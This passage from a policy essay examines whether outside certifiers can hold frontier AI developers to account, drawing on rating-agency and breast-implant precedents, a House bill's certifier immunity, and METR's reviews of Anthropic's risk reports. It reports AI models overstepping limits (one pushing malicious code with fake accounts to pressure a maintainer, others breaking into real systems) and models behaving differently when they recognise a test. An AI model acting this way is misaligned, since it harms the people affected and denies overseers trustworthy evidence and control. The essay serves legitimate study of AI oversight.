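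The rating agencies survived a much larger failure than Andersen's. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. It also acknowledged that executives had complained that it was reluctant to downgrade securities for fear of losing business. In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million in a similar settlement.

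The Justice Department said S&P's payment exceeded its profits from rating these securities between 2002 and 2007. A penalty of that size may not deter a certifier, because one that expects to get caught half the time needs to face a penalty of at least twice its profit. S&P also had the use of the money for about ten years. Clients added little to the punishment. Moody's revenue roughly tripled between 2007 and 2024, to about $7.1 billion, although part of the growth came from its data business.

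Investors found it hard to sue rating agencies because American courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment. Investors sometimes did better in other countries. In 2012 an Australian court held S&P partly liable to a group of town councils that had lost most of the money they put into a product S&P had rated AAA.

Congress tried to make rating agencies easier to sue. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, an agency that let an issuer print its rating in a prospectus could be liable as an expert if the rating was misleading. In July 2010 the agencies refused permission. SEC rules required the prospectuses of many asset-backed securities to include ratings, so issuers could not sell those securities. Within days, the SEC stopped enforcing the requirement. Bradshaw, who wants courts to hold agencies liable for negligence, describes this as one of two new liability provisions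 that officials made ineffective almost immediately. Making AI certifiers liable carries the same risk, because a certifier that the law makes indispensable can refuse to work until the law changes.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. More than 300,000 women around the world received its implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system since 1997, but EU rules did not require it to test the implants themselves. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved silicone beforehand. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

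Because PIP went bankrupt, many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, which said that PIP had deceived it too. A French court held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court revived the case in 2018. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. A German woman who sued in Germany lost. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply.

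In 2000, TÜV Rheinland could not have known how each court would rule, or that the cases would still be running 20 years later. Liability this distant and uncertain gives a certifier little reason to pay for extra visits. TÜV Rheinland also stayed in business, with revenue of more than €2 billion a year by the end of the 2010s, and it still certifies medical devices.

A direct rule probably did more good. The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years. By then, UL had been making surprise factory visits for more than a century.

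### Immunity and revocation in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, relies almost entirely on licensing to discipline IVOs. If a model that a licensed IVO has assessed causes a catastrophe, the bill protects the IVO from all suits over the losses except those for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Victims could not recover property losses from the IVO even if it had lied.

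The exception is narrow. The bill's definition of willful misconduct comes from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. To meet it, an IVO would have to act intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious and very serious risk. An IVO that skipped half its tests to save money would probably not meet that definition. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and they could not demand the IVO's documents until the court had rejected the IVO's first attempt to have the case dismissed. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's guidelines would have a complete defense.

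The bill counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. Under a literal reading, an IVO could be sued over a cyberattack that does $900 million of property damage but not over one that does $1.1 billion.

The bill's supporters say little publicly about this protection. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office leaves it out, and King doesn't discuss it. Fathom welcomes the threat of revocation for verifiers whose findings prove unreliable in practice.

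There are good arguments for some protection:

- An IVO would be judgment-proof against most of the damages from a catastrophe, so the largest claims would give it no extra reason to be careful.
- Without protection, competent firms might stay out of the market, or agree only to reports so full of disclaimers that nobody could use them. The rating agencies' refusal in 2010 makes this a realistic fear.
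- Courts would have to decide whether an IVO had been careless or merely unlucky. The Center for Democracy & Technology notes that there is little agreement about the key risks of AI or how they might arise, so a jury could easily blame an IVO for missing something that only became obvious after the disaster.

These arguments support a limit on damages better than they support immunity. The IVO with five clients worth $20 million each would lose $100 million if it lost its license. If the chance of exposure is 5%, it would need more than $400 million at stake to be deterred. Liability for up to $300 million would close the gap, if the IVO bore the cost itself or had an insurer that charged careless clients more. At a 1% chance of exposure, the gap would be $1.9 billion, and liability that large might drive IVOs away.

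Lawsuits can also make exposure more likely, because plaintiffs obtain internal documents. The bill would stop most such suits before any documents were handed over. It would also exempt IVOs' reports from freedom-of-information requests, although developers would have to publish redacted copies. IVOs and developers would have to keep the full reports and supporting materials for at least five years. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. The retention requirement partly addresses this concern.

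In their comments to the California working group, Weil and Arnold call limits on liability "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks is uncertain and nobody has found robust ways to reduce them. They were writing about protection for companies in general, but the point applies to certifiers too. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* asks whether AI auditors should owe a legal duty to the public as well as to the client. The FRONTIER Act mostly rejects a duty to the public in the case of catastrophes.

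Revocation has an advantage over a lawsuit because it can happen before a disaster. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, and must revoke the IVO's license after finding that models it verified fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Suppose the Under Secretary re-checked a random 20% of reports, the same share of readings that Gujarat's engineers re-checked, and always recognized a lenient one. An IVO with five equal clients would then no longer profit from leniency. If it were lenient in five reports in a row, it would have a 67% chance of getting caught, and those reports would take at most two and a half years.

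Whether an IVO loses its license depends on an office that doesn't exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, lists the many duties the bill gives the Under Secretary, from writing the rules for safety frameworks to handling incident reports. The bill requires revocation only after the Under Secretary finds a failure, and an official might hesitate to make that finding if it would leave developers without enough IVOs. Weil expects pressure from developers to outweigh the fear of losing a license.

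The bill also has the weakness that Andersen exposed. A senior official of the IVO must sign each report and certify that it is accurate, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers. If an assessor knowingly signed a false report, the IVO could lose its license, but the assessor would not face a fine under the bill. The PCAOB's power to bar individual auditors would be worth copying.

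### Paying certifiers to look harder

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, examine whether government could reward private regulators of AI instead of only punishing them. In their model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see its choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. The most important case is when companies develop safely only if the regulator has good tests.

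Good tests cost the regulator 1 unit, and the government offers a payment of 1.2 units. Under what Bova and colleagues call a bounty incentive, it pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. Under a vigilant incentive, it always pays unless the regulator missed unsafe behavior. The regulator's profit is as follows:

| | With good tests | With poor tests that catch nobody |
|---|---|---|
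| Bounty incentive | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because good tests deter companies from being unsafe, so the regulator has nobody to catch and cannot recover its costs. The regulator then stops investing in tests, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues add that bounties might tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations. They also warn that reputation can work as a hidden bounty if regulators win new business mainly by catching companies.

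The vigilant incentive pays for deterrence, and it works if the payment is greater than *c*/(1 − *p*²), where *c* is the extra cost of good tests and *p* is the chance that poor tests would still catch an unsafe company. With *c* = 1, the payment must exceed 1 if poor tests catch no unsafe companies (*p* = 0), and 1.33 if they catch half (*p* = 0.5).

Even with this incentive, a payment of 1.2 would not make good tests worthwhile if companies would be reckless whatever the regulator did. In the model, a government regulator that always used equally good tests would reduce risk more than the incentive does, but it would also slow companies down where the risk was too low to justify the delay. The simulations assume 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, many more than there are at the frontier.

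The larger assumption is that the government discovers every failure the regulator misses. If it discovered only one in ten, a regulator with poor tests would keep its payment 90% of the time, and the payment would have to exceed 10 units instead of 1 to make good tests worthwhile. This is the same as the honesty condition, except that the cost of good tests replaces the profit from a client. Bova and colleagues therefore want governments to be able to monitor AI companies independently, which would require much of the expertise that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary.

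## Can an outside certifier judge a frontier AI model at all?

Penalties and rewards for certifiers work only if somebody can tell a careful verdict from a careless one. That is fairly easy for a toaster, because a second laboratory can repeat the test, but two careful teams can study the same evidence about a frontier model and disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

### A toaster and a frontier model

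A toaster can hurt people in a few well-known ways, mainly by electric shock, burns and fire. A laboratory can jam the lever down with bread inside and see whether flames spread. Another laboratory that runs the same test on the same kind of toaster should get the same result. If certified toasters start fires anyway, the laboratories will eventually learn what they missed from investigators and recall notices.

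| | Toaster | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Fixed, and factory inspectors look for changes | The developer can change the model, its tools and its safeguards after release |
| Ways it can fail | Few and familiar | Partly unknown |
| Repeating a test | Gives nearly the same result | Can give a different answer each time, and experts may read the results differently |
| Feedback | Fires and recalls | Small incidents, but no catastrophe to learn from |
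| Behavior during a test | The same as in a kitchen | May differ if the model recognizes the test |

A model is easier to test than a manufactured product in one respect. Every copy is identical, so a tester can run the same scenario thousands of times without checking whether the parts have changed. But a dangerous act may be very rare. If a model completes 10,000 test tasks without once trying to get around a restriction, a standard statistical rule lets the tester be 95% confident that it would try in fewer than about three tasks in 10,000. If customers gave the model ten million tasks a day, that rate would still allow up to 3,000 attempts daily. The tester would need about 30 million tasks without an attempt to lower the limit to one a day.

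The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. If awareness explains it, the result is a poor guide to how the newer models would behave outside a test.

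METR (2026) had raised this problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with the report was that the model's ability to notice tests might weaken the evidence of its good behavior.

Ordinary products have occasionally behaved differently in tests too. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road, where one car emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it to.

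Testing a model under real conditions is also riskier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Testers must therefore choose between a realistic test, which may do damage, and a contained one, which the model may recognize as a test.

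Testers can also run out of hard enough tests. A laboratory can keep turning up the current until a breaker trips, but somebody has to invent each harder task for a model. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based partly on the trend in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

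### What today's certificates attest

Companies can already buy certificates for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers a company's procedures for managing AI. The company must assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, choose controls, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. A certifier reads the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. The company decides which parts of its business to include and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

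ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for certifiers, including what their auditors must know, how they stay impartial and how long an audit should take. It should make careless audits of procedures less likely, but it doesn't add any test of the models.

Schellman, the auditing company that also works on AIUC-1, certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. A year later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system in one of the four tests. This did not contradict the certificate, which covered Anthropic's procedures, not its models' behavior.

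UL Solutions certifies AI products under UL 3115, an "outline of investigation" that it published in October 2025 and can update faster than a full standard. According to UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, the outline applies to products as different as circuit breakers with AI-based safety functions, heating controls and customer-service chatbots. UL reviews how the customer manages quality and risk, its evidence from design and testing, and whether users can override the system. It also looks at fairness, privacy and documentation. A product that passes may carry the UL Mark. Qcells and Omniconn were the first two customers to earn a certificate, for autonomous AI systems.

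UL announced the service as "testing and assessment", but the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said in May that UL was delivering it "entirely through document review" (UL Solutions, *Building Trust in AI*, 2026). Slone also said that UL tests how a system responds under different conditions. His two statements are hard to reconcile unless UL relies on tests that its customers run. UL also relied on a customer's staff to run the tests at Federal Pacific, but its inspector at least watched them.

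Slone says the certificate applies to one version of a product in one use at one time, and that UL does not claim AI is "safe" in a broad sense. A shopper who sees the familiar mark may not make that distinction. UL might reasonably certify a chatbot that answers questions about electricity bills, even if the model behind it could help somebody plan a cyberattack when used in another way.

Both certificates can show that a company has somebody responsible for asking whether a frontier model has dangerous abilities, whether it would hide them, and whether the developer's safeguards would contain it. They can also show that the company has a record of the answers, but not that the answers are right. That is useful to a bank choosing a supplier, but it is not much evidence about catastrophic risk.

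### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most thorough attempts to answer these questions from outside. They concern the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August gives one chapter to misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The chapter argues that:

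- the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities;
- known misalignment would do little harm;
- severe misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely to run through a model's whole behavior;
- monitoring and other controls would probably stop most of the remaining dangers.

The report also lists ways the argument could fail. Models might detect tests more often than Anthropic thinks, or their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

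METR published its review of this chapter, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review came before the arrangement that gave METR employees access to Anthropic's internal tools. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing and asked only for small changes.

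Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to make models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public version got too favorable an impression.

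A certifier relying on this review could have certified only that the models were probably safe because they were not yet capable enough to be dangerous. The certificate could not have covered the next, more capable model, and METR's trouble with Mythos 5 shows how hard it may be to tell when a model has become that capable.

Better access did not remove the uncertainty. Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and a large amount of other nonpublic data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research. In its companion assessment, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers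 at both organizations were very uncertain. An evaluator could normally settle whether a circuit breaker trips by seeing more of its test data, but METR still could not settle how close the models were to the danger.

The reviews have been more successful at finding mistakes. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. This evidence included METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. A certifier that had to decide before release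 would not have had all of it.

METR's involvement also helped uncover one of the four break-ins. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found the fourth there. METR had not yet read these transcripts, so the need to hand over a complete set was apparently enough to expose the gap. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

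### Four levels of assurance

A review based on one report and a review based on months inside a company both count as "independent", so readers need a way to tell how much each can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its 48 authors include Weil, Dean Ball and people from METR, Fathom and UL Solutions, who favor quite different institutions. Not all 48 endorse every claim.

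| Level | Access | What auditors can judge | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited; auditors rely heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More nonpublic information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
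| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the company's account independently | The same, and whether the company has seriously deceived the auditors | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, auditors might need to interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, its training, the company's use of computing power and the records of its safety decisions. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarize material too sensitive to share. METR's experience at OpenAI is a reason to be cautious about that, because METR had to rely on a model it was investigating.

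METR's October review seems to belong at AAL-1, since its only source was Anthropic's report. The November work is closer to AAL-2, but it covered only one kind of risk, not the whole company. At AAL-4, an auditor would have to rule out the kind of deception that Federal Pacific practiced on UL. For AI, that might mean confirming that the model under test is the one the company uses, and that the company has not trained another in secret.

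A high level of assurance also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Automated checks would detect changes between full audits, much as UL's factory inspections do for physical products.

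### Too few assessors

Deeper audits need more people from a small profession. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) still described AI assurance as an emerging field in July 2025. METR has six employees with access to Anthropic's internal tools. Teams of that size at all six companies in the Joint Commitment would take 36 people, or 72 if each company had a second team to provide a second opinion. The teams would also need specialists in biology and information security, whom METR's team may not include.

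Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could form consortia or hire subcontractors to cover what they lack. They also want an accreditation program with separate endorsements for different specialties, so that expertise in cyberattacks alone would not qualify someone to certify a model's biological safety. OSHA similarly limits its laboratories.

Expertise isn't enough if the company decides what the experts may look at. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) argues that assessors need to be free to choose the scope of their inquiry and to describe their findings in their own words. OpenAI did not fully grant METR either freedom in the Hugging Face inquiry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more modest role for outside assessments, which would confirm a company's claims or supplement its expertise "where appropriate", alongside the company's own assessments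 of a model's capabilities and safeguards. An assessor with only that role might never examine a danger that the company had overlooked.

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* adds that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. The law gives employers considerable room to decide that it doesn't cover their tool. Researchers who checked 391 employers in 2024 found that only 18 had posted an audit.

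### Claims too vague to verify

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" comes too early. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in but writes in a personal capacity, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A developer can report good scores on alignment tests, but training may have merely taught the model to do well on those tests. Companies' safety claims, such as "the risk is low", are also too general for an auditor to prove or disprove, unlike the claim that a circuit breaker trips at 27 amps.

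Cotra proposes that outside investigators work more like scientists, looking for new evidence about specific dangers and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers could then judge the evaluators as well as the model, so companies would find it harder to hire a friendly evaluator without being noticed. Companies could also learn from one another's safety methods, which they seldom share privately.

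The main difficulty is that the most useful evidence is often secret, as it was in METR's November assessment. Hassabis's proposed body would also keep its tests secret, and outsiders cannot check a result when both the test and the evidence are secret. Evaluators could partly solve this by publishing their methods while keeping the exact test questions private, and having a second evaluator with full access repeat the work.

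### Many methods or one pool of skill

Immature testing methods can be a reason to favor either a market of certifiers or a single body. Hadfield and Clark favor a market because nobody yet knows which tests work, so they think several companies should try different ones. An official standard written now might require every developer to pass the wrong tests for years. One of engineer27's readers had waited four years for UL to authorize a new class of fire suppressant, and a single AI body might be just as slow to accept a new testing method.

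Suppose a model has a hidden danger, and five evaluators with quite different methods each have a 30% chance of finding it. If all five examine the model, there is an 83% chance that at least one will find the danger. If they all use the same method, the chance may be no better than 30%.

In a market, however, each developer would usually hire only one evaluator, so the chance of finding the danger would be 30% again. A single body that combined the five teams' skills might raise that chance to 50%, which is worse than five separate examinations but better than one. Such a body could also compare companies, as METR did on a small scale in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. UL also began as a single laboratory, when hardly anybody knew how to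 test electrical goods, and it developed its methods before it had serious competitors.

Variety helps most if evaluators share what they learn. When one finds a new danger in its client's model, the others can look for it in their own clients' models only if the first explains how it found it. Competing certifiers sell their methods, so they have a reason not to share them. Donors or a government could pay for research on shared methods, much as insurers once paid for UL's laboratory. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which many private auditors would work under one nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, with government approving its standards. Cotra expects the whole industry to need shared standards eventually, but thinks the evidence needed to write them doesn't exist yet.

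Whether evaluators should use common tests or devise their own may depend on how their verdicts are used. If evaluators only advise, they can try unusual methods that might reveal something, with little harm if the methods fail. But if a developer needs a favorable verdict before release, it will look for a method that its model passes, and a regulator without an agreed standard can't easily tell whether a certifier's new method is original or just lenient. That favors common minimum tests for any compulsory certificate, with other evaluators free to go beyond them.

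Common tests would still not settle what to do with a verdict like METR's in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but they doubted that their methods would detect a higher risk. A pass/fail certifier would have to turn that into a yes or a no. Someone, presumably a legislature, would have to decide in advance whether a developer may release a model when competent assessors can't tell if it is safe.
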